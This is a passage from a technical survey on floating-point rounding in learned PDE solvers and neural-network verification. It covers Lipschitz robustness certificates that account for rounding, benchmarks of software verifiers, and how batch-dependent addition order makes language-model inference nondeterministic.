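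For example, take cells with areas 1 and 2 that share a face of length 1. The correct weights are 1 and 0.5, but suppose the network returns 1 and 0.51. With a flux of 10 and a time step of 0.025, the first cell loses 0.25 units of mass and the second gains 0.255, so the total mass rises by 0.005. The paper reports no measurements of conservation error. Learning one length for each face and using one fixed area for each cell would restore exact cancellation.

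| Property of CPGNet | Does it hold for any weights? |
|---|---|
| Equal and opposite fluxes at a face | Yes |
| Constant total, apart from flow through the boundary | No, the geometric weights must match the cell areas |
| Positive density and pressure at the faces | Yes, in exact arithmetic |
| Positive density and pressure in the cells | No |
| Stability with long time steps | No, tests are the only evidence |

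The face values are positive because the decoder ends with an exponential. In 32-bit arithmetic, the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to zero, so guaranteeing positivity requires a limit on the decoder's output. The update can also make a cell's density negative even when its face densities are positive. For example, a cell with density 1 that loses 2 in one step ends at −1.

The time steps are very long. In one test they are 0.025, while the conventional solver that produced the training data needed steps between 0.0001 and 0.00001. This can work partly because twelve layers carry information across twelve neighbours. In that test, a wave in the incoming flow crosses roughly ten points per step, so the relevant information can arrive in time. Accuracy requires this, but it doesn't prevent errors from growing.

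Jiang and colleagues tested CPGNet on four families of flows with varying shapes and speeds. Each family had 300 simulations for training and 20 for testing, each 80 time steps long. The table compares CPGNet's root-mean-square errors over whole simulations with those of the best of three other networks. For scale, the undisturbed gas has density 1.4 and pressure 1.

| Flow | Mach number | Density error, CPGNet | Density error, best other | Pressure error, CPGNet | Pressure error, best other |
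|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over a bump | 1.5–2.5 | 0.015 | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.059 |
| Over a forward-facing step | 2.5–3.5 | 0.134 | 0.337 | 0.244 | 0.623 |
| Shock passing a corner | 2.5–3.5 | 0.110 | 0.215 | 0.232 | 0.439 |
| Around an elliptic cylinder | 1.4–2.2 | 0.047 | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.067 |

The advantage is large for the first three families but only about 20% for the cylinder. For one simulation of flow over a step, CPGNet took 2 seconds and the high-resolution solver took 457.5 seconds. These results support the design, but they do not rule out an unstable run with some other obstacle or speed.

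### The cost in accuracy

Building a property into the architecture restricts the functions a network can represent, which *Enforcing governing equation constraints in neural PDE solvers via training-free projections* (2025) lists as a drawback. But a restriction that excludes only wrong answers can improve accuracy, and in FluxNet's tests the result depended on how the constraint was built into the network.

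| Test | Constraint | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | None | 0.0081 |
| Traffic | Outputs squashed between 0 and 1, with a penalty for changing the total | 0.0827 |
| Traffic | FluxNet's limited transfers | 0.0028 |
| Shallow water (depth) | None | 0.0059 |
| Shallow water (depth) | Penalty for changing the total | 0.0116 |
| Shallow water (depth) | FluxNet's limited transfers | 0.0014 |

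All the networks in each test share the same basic architecture. Squashing the outputs kept the traffic density in range but made the error ten times larger. The limited transfers improved accuracy in both tests, probably because real traffic and water also move from one place to the next.

Shaffer and colleagues' constrained model did better than the best competitor on flow in pipes, with an error of 0.11% against 0.38%, but worse on airfoils, with 0.82% against 0.41%. They acknowledge that the stability constraints restrict what the model can learn. Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Geometric and Physical Constraints Synergistically Enhance Neural PDE Surrogates*, found that physical constraints consistently improved accuracy for shallow water and turbulence, though building in symmetries helped more.

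Nasser and Adcroft also trained a flux limiter, using a penalty to discourage new peaks and dips. Averaged over a range of shapes, the best of 20 training runs had an error of 0.043, against 0.062 for a classical limiter. But on a smooth wave, the learned limiter's error shrank more slowly as the grid became finer, with an average order of 1.78 against 1.96. On the finest grid, the classical limiter was more accurate. The learned limiter has only two inputs, the local curvature and the number of cells crossed per step, so a program could check the TVD bounds over the limiter's whole input range. This would be far harder for a twelve-layer graph network.

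## A robustness check that accounts for a network's rounding errors

Multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives a bound on the network's slope, and this bound can keep a learned flux stable. The same kind of bound can show that small changes to an image will not change how a network classifies it. Most programs that check this assume exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) proves a version of the check for networks that run in floating-point arithmetic. The proof builds on theorems about rounding errors that other researchers wrote for numerical linear algebra, so part of the theory behind verified solvers carries over to trained networks.

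### The Lipschitz check

A classifier computes one score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. It is robust at an input x, for a radius ε, if it picks the same class for every input within distance ε of x. The distance between two inputs is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. A radius of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3, or all 784 pixels to change by about 0.011 each. Robustness is a precise specification, but it doesn't require the classifier to be correct, since a network that classifies every image as a 7 is robust at every input.

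The check uses margins. The margin over another class is the winning score minus that class's score. Suppose that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L × d. The number L is called a Lipschitz constant. No input within distance ε can then change the result if, for every other class,

margin > L × ε

If the margin is 2, L is 5 and the radius is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 1.5, so it stays positive.

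To find an L, one multiplies the norms of all the weight matrices except the last, then multiplies the result by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last matrix. The ReLU function between layers needs no factor because it never moves two values further apart. This L is usually larger than necessary, so the check may reject a robust input, but in exact arithmetic it never accepts one that isn't robust.

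### A certifier verified for exact arithmetic

Tobler, Syeda and Murray wrote this check in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that the code certifies only robust outputs (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025). The program calculates the constants once for each network, then checks each output in about 8 milliseconds. It uses exact fractions, so its own arithmetic doesn't round.

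An earlier certifier by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson had no such proof, and Tobler and colleagues found three faults in it:

- It certified any output whose scores were all equal, although the smallest change can break a tie.
- It added 10⁻⁹ to the length of a vector to avoid dividing by zero, which made the norms come out too small for layers with small weights.
- For a network with extremely small weights, rounding gave an L of 0, so the program certified every output at every radius.

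The proof rules out all three faults, and the verified program still certifies nearly as many images as the unverified one. It certified 95.74% of the 10,000 MNIST test images at a radius of 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the unverified program. It certified 83.65% on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) at a radius of 0.25 and 46.12% on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) at 0.141, both within 0.3 percentage points of the unverified program's results.

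The theorem describes the network in real arithmetic, as Tobler and colleagues acknowledge. This places it at the level of the exact algorithm in Appel and Bindel's four levels, whereas the deployed program rounds its results.

### False certificates

This gap had already caused errors in other verifiers. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which should either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They darkened test images until MIPVerify only just certified them as robust, then searched for tiny changes that altered the computed class. They used five ways of calculating the same network, each with its own rounding errors, and 32 images from each of two datasets. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an input that contradicted MIPVerify's result.

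CROWN, which is incomplete, meaning it sometimes cannot decide, did better. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its loose bounds protected it from rounding errors on these images. Jia and Rinard had to design a network specifically to make it fail. They recommended that sound verifiers state which inference code their results apply to.

The Lipschitz check also has loose bounds, but they are not always loose enough to absorb the rounding. Murray tested the three networks from the Dafny work, and for each one the search found 30 pairs of nearly identical inputs for which the verified certifier guaranteed the same class but the 32-bit network computed different ones. The radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Ordinary images store brightness in steps of 1/255, so two different images are at least 0.0039 apart, and none of these pairs could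 consist of two ordinary images.

A second search started from the certified test images and used the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. It found no false certificates for the normally trained networks, although such a search can miss some. When an adversary had tampered with the weights, the three models produced 24, 204 and 370 false certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii.

None of this contradicts the Dafny proof, which is correct about the exact network. But the same statement about the 32-bit network is false.

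### Why rounding needs a separate bound

A Lipschitz constant calculated directly for the rounded network would be far too large to use, because rounded results change in jumps. For example, adding 1 to 2⁻²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic gives a sum halfway between two representable numbers, which rounds down to 1. Adding 1 to the next larger 32-bit number gives a sum that rounds up to 1 + 2⁻²³. The input has changed by 2⁻⁴⁷ and the output by 2⁻²³, about 17 million times as much, although in exact arithmetic the two changes would be equal. A network layer performs the same operation when it adds an offset, so the constant would have to cover every such jump.

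Murray instead keeps the constant L of the exact network and bounds the distance between the exact and the rounded margins separately. Let E₁ be a bound on that distance at the image x, and E₂ a bound that holds for every input within ε of x. For any such input x′,

rounded margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x′ − E₂

exact margin at x′ ≥ exact margin at x − L × ε

exact margin at x ≥ rounded margin at x − E₁

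Together these give the new check:

rounded margin at x > L × ε + E₁ + E₂

In the example with a margin of 2 and L × ε equal to 1.5, the certificate now requires E₁ + E₂ to be below 0.5. The remaining work is to calculate E₁ and E₂.

### One dot product

The rough rounding bound given earlier for a sum of n products, called a dot product, has an exact version. For an MNIST image, each dot product in the first layer has 784 terms. Each term goes through at most 784 roundings, one when the program multiplies and at most 783 when it adds. Each rounding changes a term by a factor between 1 − u and 1 + u, where u is the unit roundoff. For n terms, the total relative change to any term is therefore at most

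γ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 ≤ nu / (1 − nu)

The simpler expression on the right is the standard textbook bound and requires nu to be below 1. In 32-bit arithmetic u is about 5.96 × 10⁻⁸, so for 784 terms

nu ≈ 0.00004673

nu / (1 − nu) ≈ 0.00004673

The two agree to four digits because nu is so small. The dot product's error is at most this number, about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, times the sum of the absolute values of its terms.

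Suppose that every pixel is 0.5 and every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02. Each term is then 0.01 or −0.01, the absolute values add up to 7.84, and the error is at most about 0.00037. If all the weights are positive, the true answer is 7.84 and this error is negligible. If half are negative, the true answer is 0, but the computed one can still be off by up to 0.00037. The theorem uses absolute values because a bound relative to the answer would be impossible in this second case.

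The calculation above leaves out the error from results too close to zero for the format to represent accurately. In 32-bit arithmetic, this adds an absolute error of at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰ per product, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴³ for 784 terms.

### The library behind the bound

Murray could build on *LAProof* (2023), in which Kellison, Appel and colleagues had proved the dot-product bound in Coq, together with bounds for products of matrices and vectors. Their theorems start from a formal model of IEEE 754, include the errors near zero, and keep the exact form (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, where textbooks often drop the smaller terms.

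For a matrix W and a vector z, the library proves that

computed Wz = (W + ΔW)z + η

where each entry of ΔW is at most γ times the size of the corresponding entry of W, and η collects the tiny errors near zero. The rounded product is thus almost the exact product for a slightly different matrix. This form, called a backward error bound, separates the rounding from the question of how much a small change in the matrix matters. For a solver, the answer to that question depends on the equation's stability. For a network, it depends on the norms of the trained weights.

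Kellison and colleagues had solvers in mind. They note that extending the string proof to more dimensions would require formal error bounds for linear algebra, and that their matrix theorem could have given the spring proof a tighter, more general rounding bound. They also proved that a C function for multiplying a sparse matrix by a vector performs the floating-point calculation their theorem describes. The Rocq Prover package *rocq-laproof* now also covers C programs for dense matrices.

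Few such libraries exist. Fountoulakis and colleagues found that none of the 1,040 entries in Isabelle's main proof archive covers rounding errors in linear algebra. Their Lean library builds its theorems in the same order as *LAProof*, starting with the rounding of one addition and moving on to bounds for sums, dot products, matrix-vector products and matrix products. None of these theorems requires the numbers in the matrix to come from an equation.

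### From one layer to the next

To bound the error of a whole network, Murray tracks two numbers through its layers. The first, r, is a limit on the length of the vector that enters a layer in exact arithmetic. The second, D, is a limit on how far the rounded vector can be from the exact one. At the start, r is the length of the image plus ε, and D is 0 because the network receives the image exactly as stored. For a layer with weights W and offsets b,

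new r = ‖W‖ × r + ‖b‖

new D = (‖W‖ + κ × ‖|W|‖) × D + κ × ‖|W|‖ × r + u × ‖b‖

Here ‖W‖ is the norm of W, |W| is W with its minus signs removed, and κ is (1 + u)ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, which accounts for rounding in the dot product and one further rounding when the program adds the offset. The formula for D also has a negligible term for errors near zero.

Suppose that an image of length 10 enters a layer with 784 inputs and no offsets, that ‖W‖ is 1 and ‖|W|‖ is 5, and that ε is 0.3. Then κ is about 0.0000468, r is 10.3, and the first layer gives

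D = 0.0000468 × 5 × 10.3 ≈ 0.0024

If the next layer has 128 inputs and the same norms, it adds about 0.0004, for a total of 0.0028. The first layer contributes most of the error because its dot products are the longest.

This is the method from the spring example, with layers in place of time steps. As in the string proof, errors from earlier layers are multiplied by signed coefficients, so the bound allows for cancellation. The term for new rounding errors involves |W| because these errors depend only on the sizes of the products.

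The error bounds hold only if no result overflows, which for 32-bit numbers means exceeding about 3.4 × 10³⁸. For each layer, the certifier checks that no single product can be that large, and that no dot product can be, even after rounding and adding the offset. Both checks use the limit r + D on the length of the rounded input. The formula for the next D is valid only if nothing in the layer overflows. The argument isn't circular, because D is known to be 0 at the start and the certifier finishes each layer's overflow check before calculating the next D.

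The string proof took the range of its values from the wave equation. Here the range comes from the image and the norms of the weights. The certifier therefore has to calculate this range for each network, but the theorem covers all weights.

For the last layer, the certifier bounds the error in the difference between two scores. The network rounds each score separately, so the errors may add up even if the two rows of weights are almost identical.

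All these bounds assume the worst at every layer. Before deployment, running the network on the same image in 64-bit arithmetic as well can tighten them. The measured distance between the two runs just before the last layer, plus the very small proved bound for the 64-bit run, limits the 32-bit error at that image and so reduces E₁. This measurement doesn't cover the inputs around the image, but the 64-bit run also gives the length of the vector entering each layer, which is often far less than r. Adding the most that a move of ε could change this length gives a smaller limit on the length for all those inputs, and so a smaller E₂.

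### Norms that are never too small

Every part of the check needs an upper bound on the norms. Leino and colleagues' certifier used the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small, which may lead to a false certificate.

Tobler and colleagues, like Murray, use Gram iteration, which approaches a matrix's norm from above. Multiplying a matrix by its own transpose squares the norm, and the norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The program multiplies the matrix by its transpose, repeats this on the result several times, and takes the Frobenius norm of the final matrix. It then takes the square root once for each multiplication.

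For example, the 2 × 2 identity matrix has norm 1, but its Frobenius norm is √2, or about 1.414. One round of the iteration reduces this estimate to 1.189, two rounds to 1.091, and twelve to 1.00008. These improvements matter because errors in the norms multiply across layers. On Murray's networks, the Frobenius norm and a similar simple formula overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, which would make L between ten thousand and ten billion times too large.

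The calculation took 19 hours with exact fractions for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray instead does the certifier's matrix products in 64-bit arithmetic, bounds their rounding errors with the same dot-product theorem used for the network's, and adds the bounds to the result. This takes 19.5 seconds, and the norms match the earlier ones to within 4 parts in 100 billion.

### What the guarantee costs

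Murray tested the certifier on six networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. They are the three image networks, one for the particle physics dataset HIGGS, and two for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified.

| Dataset | Radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
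| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The new check also rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. The loss is small except on CIFAR-10, where it is 27 percentage points without the measurements and 13 with them. Rounding errors grow with the length of the image, while L × ε grows with the radius. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 numbers each, and their average length is 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times for the EMNIST images. On CIFAR-10, the rounding terms E₁ + E₂ are on average slightly larger than L × ε. Network size does not explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and loses only about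 1 point.

Wider layers also increase the loss moderately. When Murray widened the layers of a HIGGS network from 128 to 1,024 neurons, the loss rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points. With the measurements, it was at most 1.4 points.

Precision matters much more. In 64-bit arithmetic, the check loses no certificates when it accounts for rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, u is 2⁻¹¹, so nu is 0.38 for an MNIST image and 1.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. The bounds are then so large that the check certifies nothing.

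### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zürich, also accounts for floating-point errors. GPUPoly, its graphics-processor version, encloses each neuron's output between two linear expressions, much as ∂-CROWN does for the residual of an equation. In its standard 32-bit setting, GPUPoly certified almost no images on four of the five image networks, so Murray compared the new check with a more lenient version of GPUPoly. This version analyses the network in 64-bit arithmetic and accounts for the 32-bit rounding of products, but does not fully account for the rounding of additions. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and the verifier certified.

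| Dataset | Lipschitz check, exact | Lipschitz check, 32-bit with measurements | ERAN, exact | ERAN, 32-bit (generous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 |

ERAN does better than the Lipschitz check on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 when both methods ignore rounding. When ERAN accounts for rounding, it loses most of its certificates on three of the datasets, because it widens its bounds at every product and the widening compounds through the network. The Lipschitz check instead subtracts a single total for rounding error from the margin at the end. It is also faster, taking 2 to 16 milliseconds per image on a laptop processor, while ERAN takes 92 to 547 milliseconds on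 a data-centre graphics processor.

The comparison isn't entirely even. ERAN limits the change to each pixel separately, so Murray gave it a smaller set of changes to check, which makes its task easier. But all the networks were trained to keep L small, which favours the Lipschitz check. In an ordinary network, the product of the norms is often too large for the check to certify much, even in exact arithmetic.

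### What the proof leaves out

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, including the Gram iteration with its rounding errors. The proof assumes ten standard facts about matrix norms as axioms, plus at most six axioms from Rocq's own library. But the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. On the three image networks, its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the results of the verified Dafny program, whose theorem concerns networks without rounding errors. Murray checked the rest of the certifier by careful audit. Generating the certifier's code from the Rocq proof would produce a verified program that accounts for rounding, but Murray leaves that to future work.

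The certifier handles only dense networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, and only with ReLU between the layers. The theorem also covers other functions that the computer evaluates without rounding, as it does ReLU, which returns either its input or zero. Computing functions such as tanh and the exponential involves rounding, so the theorem doesn't cover the BEACONS networks or the decoder in CPGNet. Murray expects each of these functions to add one more term to the bound. Convolutions, which many image networks use, probably fit the theorem already because they are also multiplications by a matrix, but the certifier doesn't support them.

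The theorem also assumes that the hardware and software follow IEEE 754. TensorFlow, a widely used library for running networks, replaces the smallest 32-bit numbers with zero, which the standard does not allow by default, so Murray ran the experiments on other software. A version of the bounds that covers TensorFlow's behaviour exists on paper but not yet in Rocq.

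## The program that runs: C code, operation order and hardware

Murray's theorem describes a network as a series of rounded operations. A deployed network is a program, and its output also depends on the compiler, the mathematical library and the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Boldo and colleagues addressed this for the vibrating string by verifying the C code itself. Researchers have tried to do the same for neural networks with automatic tools.

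### Software verifiers on network code

A software verifier takes a program that contains an assertion, such as "the output is never negative", and tries either to prove that the assertion holds for every input or to find an input that breaks it. Unlike most network verifiers, it follows the rules of floating-point arithmetic. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight of these tools on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 C programs.

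Rounding can make even very short programs fail. The SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), sometimes replaces tanh in neural networks. In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 when x is 15 and 0.93749994 when x is 15.00000286. Adding 1 to the second input gives a number halfway between two representable numbers, and the computer rounds it up. The denominator then grows by a larger fraction than the numerator, so the result decreases.

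The 912 tasks range from single functions to whole networks. The last column of the table shows how many of them ESBMC, one of the eight tools, answered correctly.

| Subject of the task | Tasks | Example of a property | Correct (ESBMC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 58 | The cosine is never above 1 | 25 |
| Activation functions (such as tanh) | 57 | The output never falls as the input rises | 27 |
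| Single layers | 86 | Multiplying by the identity matrix changes nothing | 72 |
| Hopfield networks, which repair corrupted inputs | 80 | The output stays above a given value | 0 |
| Networks that encode logical formulas | 96 | No input satisfies the formula | 16 |
| Networks trained to imitate a polynomial | 96 | The error stays below a threshold | 6 |
| Networks with a known Lipschitz constant | 108 | The output stays within the range this constant allows | 16 |
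| Networks from a verification competition | 331 | The output obeys a safety constraint | 0 |

The assertion is true in 450 tasks and false in 462. Manino and colleagues determined the right answer for functions of one variable by trying every 32-bit input. They built most of the other networks so that the answer was known in advance.

The competition networks were harder to label because the original verdicts came from verifiers that assume exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues reran the known counterexamples on the C code and dropped two of the 208 false properties, whose counterexamples no longer worked. They had no such check for the 125 true properties, so those labels still depend on the assumption of exact arithmetic.

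Each tool had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task. The table shows the results for the 2024 versions, without added code for the mathematical library.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 864 |
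| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 903 |

CBMC solved the most tasks, but about a quarter of its verdicts were false alarms, in which it reported a violation that doesn't exist. PeSCo made the more dangerous mistake of declaring false assertions true, which it did ten times. The paper's text gives 440 unfinished tasks for CBMC, but its tables add up to 420.

ESBMC gave no wrong answers, but it ran out of time on 539 tasks and out of memory on 211. It solved 124 of the 201 tasks about single functions and layers, but only 38 of the 711 about whole networks. Among the networks with a known Lipschitz constant, it proved true assertions only for the smallest, whose layers are four neurons wide. On wider ones it succeeded only when the assertion was false, since one counterexample is enough to disprove an assertion.

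### The mathematical library

IEEE 754 requires correctly rounded results for basic arithmetic and square roots, but it only recommends functions such as the exponential. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of its mathematical library to whoever implements it. The same C code can therefore give different outputs with different libraries, and a verifier can't determine exactly what a call to tanh returns from the C code alone.

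2LS stops when it finds such a call. CBMC usually lets the function return any number, sometimes limited to a sensible range such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. This explains most of its false alarms.

Manino and colleagues then added the source code of two real libraries to the tasks: MUSL, whose results are usually accurate to within a small error, and CORE-MATH, which rounds correctly. With MUSL, CBMC's wrong verdicts fell from 121 to 25 and Pinaka's from 82 to 5, while their numbers of correct verdicts changed little. ESBMC did worse, with 147 correct verdicts and three wrong ones, probably because it had more code to analyse. With CORE-MATH, ESBMC gave 131 correct verdicts and no wrong ones.

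A tool's results can also change from one version to the next. On the same 912 tasks, the 2023 version of ESBMC gave 436 correct verdicts and 295 wrong ones, 210 of which declared a false assertion true. Manino and colleagues, who help to develop ESBMC, traced the surge in this kind of error to a bug in k-induction, an algorithm for proving properties of loops. Nobody had noticed the bug until they released the first version of their benchmark. The 2025 version gave 231 correct verdicts and ten wrong ones, and the 2026 version gave 114 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. When a tool returns only a verdict, with no proof for a kernel to check, the whole tool is part of the trusted base.

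### Correct bounds on the wrong calculation

The C programs in the benchmark fix the order of every addition, but most networks run on libraries that set the order to suit the hardware. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that a verifier can compute correct bounds on a network's exact output that still don't contain the deployed program's output.

In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ depends on the order of the additions. Just above 2⁵³, neighbouring floating-point numbers are 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 lies halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2⁵³. Adding −2⁵³ then gives 0, but if the program adds the 1 last, the result is 1.

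A verifier based on interval arithmetic replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. After every operation, it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact result stays between them.

| Order | Computed result | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 2⁵³ + (1 − 2⁵³) | 1 | 1 to 1 |

All three intervals contain the exact answer, 1. But if the verifier uses the second order and the hardware uses the first, the verifier guarantees a result of exactly 1 and the program returns 0. Using more digits in the verifier wouldn't help, because the interval is already correct for the exact sum.

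Suppose a program may add its numbers in any order, using IEEE 754 arithmetic with one fixed rounding mode. Szász and colleagues prove that, for some inputs and some order of addition in the verifier, the verifier's interval misses a result that the program can produce. With the usual rounding mode, the numbers 1, 1 and 2⁵³ are enough to prove this. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ makes no rounding error, so its interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2. A program that starts with 2⁵³ loses both 1s to rounding and returns 2⁵³.

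Szász and colleagues also prove that if the verifier uses the same order of operations and the same number format as the program, its interval contains the program's output. If the order can vary, the verifier needs one order that produces the lowest possible result and another that produces the highest. Trying every order is impractical for long sums, since there are already more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't reliably find the lowest result. The researchers suspect that the general problem is NP-hard, which would mean that no efficient method is likely to exist.

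More elaborate verifiers have the same weakness. Many of them, including CROWN and ERAN, track linear expressions instead of plain intervals, but for a sum of fixed numbers these methods reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it. Szász and colleagues know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary, despite a contrary claim in ERAN's manual. Networks can also be deliberately built to behave differently in different environments, and every verifier that Szász and colleagues tested missed at least one such network.

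### Why the order changes

The clearest measurements of this effect come from language models. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it calculates a score for every possible next token. At a setting called temperature 0, it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should give the same text.

For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), the company Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one different token can change everything after it.

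Thinking Machines found that a language model's results varied with the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together, which depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common explanation is that the processors in a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive, but the usual routines for running language models don't work this way. Repeating the same matrix product on the same data gave identical bits every time.

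Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate the mechanism with a sum of four numbers. If the batch contains only one request, the routine splits the sum between two processors so that neither is idle. If it contains four, each processor can add up whole requests by itself. Take the numbers 2²⁴, 1, 1 and −2²⁴ in 32-bit arithmetic:

one request: (2²⁴ + 1) + (1 − 2²⁴) = 1

four requests: ((2²⁴ + 1) + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0

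The exact answer is 2, so both results are wrong. Neither calculation is random, but someone who sends the same request twice may get different results.

Some routines give different results from one run to the next even when nothing else changes. *Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) describes a model that was run twice on Nvidia's GH200 chips, with results that matched bit for bit at only 30% of positions. The cause was one library's routine for attention, the step in which a language model combines information from earlier tokens. Every position matched when that routine was switched off.

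### What a fixed order costs

Thinking Machines wrote routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. These routines are slower because no single order is efficient for both small and large batches. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, and Zhao and colleagues also measured the slowdown from such routines.

| Source | Measurement | Ordinary routines | Fixed order |
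|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Time to generate 1,000 short texts | 26 s | 42 s |
| Gond and colleagues | Tokens per second, 11 requests together | 931 | 415 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Time for one step, 32 requests together | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |

In the second test, only one of the 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, but the whole batch slowed down. The size of the slowdown varies widely with the model and the software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specially designed routines with "minimal performance overhead", whereas Zhao and colleagues saw tokens per second fall by up to 74%.

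There are faster ways to get the same guarantee. Zhao and colleagues keep the ordinary fast routines but always give them the same batch size. Their system processes each prompt alone, then pads every later batch to 256 places with dummy entries. This produced 15% to 324% more tokens per second than fixed-order routines. It works best on a busy server, because with a single active request almost all the computation goes to dummy entries.

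Gond and colleagues instead generate tokens using whatever order of operations is fastest, then recalculate them in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching token and continues. More than half of the requests never needed this correction. Differences are rare because rounding can change the choice of token only when the two best scores are very close. Murray's robustness check uses the same margin between the two best scores, but for classes instead of tokens.

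Zhao and colleagues also prove that their system always gives the same text for the same request. If two runs have reached the same state, and the next step performs the same operations in the same order, both runs choose the same token and reach the same new state. The proof doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it holds for any weights. It is a proof on paper, and it relies on tests showing that each routine gives the same result wherever a request sits in the batch. It also assumes the same hardware, software, number format and division of the model among processors.

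*BlockLock* (2026) includes similar conditions in its formal definition of reproducibility. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can change the routines' inputs. A complete specification would have to cover both the routines and this software.

### Solvers on parallel machines

Programs that solve equations have the same problem when they run on many processors. In a simple finite-volume solver, the update for each cell uses only a few neighbours, and the code can fix the order of those operations. But for a sum over the whole grid, each processor adds up its own cells before the program combines the partial sums, so using more processors changes the order of the additions.

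The order of additions can affect more than the last digits of a total. An iterative solver often stops when a sum of squared errors falls below a tolerance. If the sum is very close to the tolerance, changing the order may make the solver run another iteration or stop sooner. Order does not affect the highest wave speed found on the grid, which the CFL condition requires, because taking a maximum involves no rounding.

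A learned flux can also break conservation, which depends on two neighbouring cells using the same flux at their shared face. Suppose the cells are on different processors, and each processor runs the network with a different batch size. One might get a flux of 10 and the other 10.00001. With a step ratio Δt/Δx of 0.1, the total then changes by a millionth at every step, in addition to the rounding errors of the update itself. Calculating the flux once and using it for both cells avoids this, whatever the network's weights.

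### Making a proof apply to the deployed program

A fixed order meets the condition in the positive result of Szász and colleagues. If the verifier uses the same order, number format and rounding as the program, its bounds hold for the program. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes routines that keep the same order on different graphics chips, because the order depends only on the matrix dimensions. A fixed order doesn't make the answer more accurate. For example, a program that always computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ always returns 0 instead of 1.

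In fixed-point arithmetic, the order of additions does not affect the result. Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as whole multiples of a fixed unit, so adding them is integer addition, which is exact as long as nothing overflows. For example, a sum of 784 products of 8-bit integers is at most about 13 million, which fits in a 32-bit integer.

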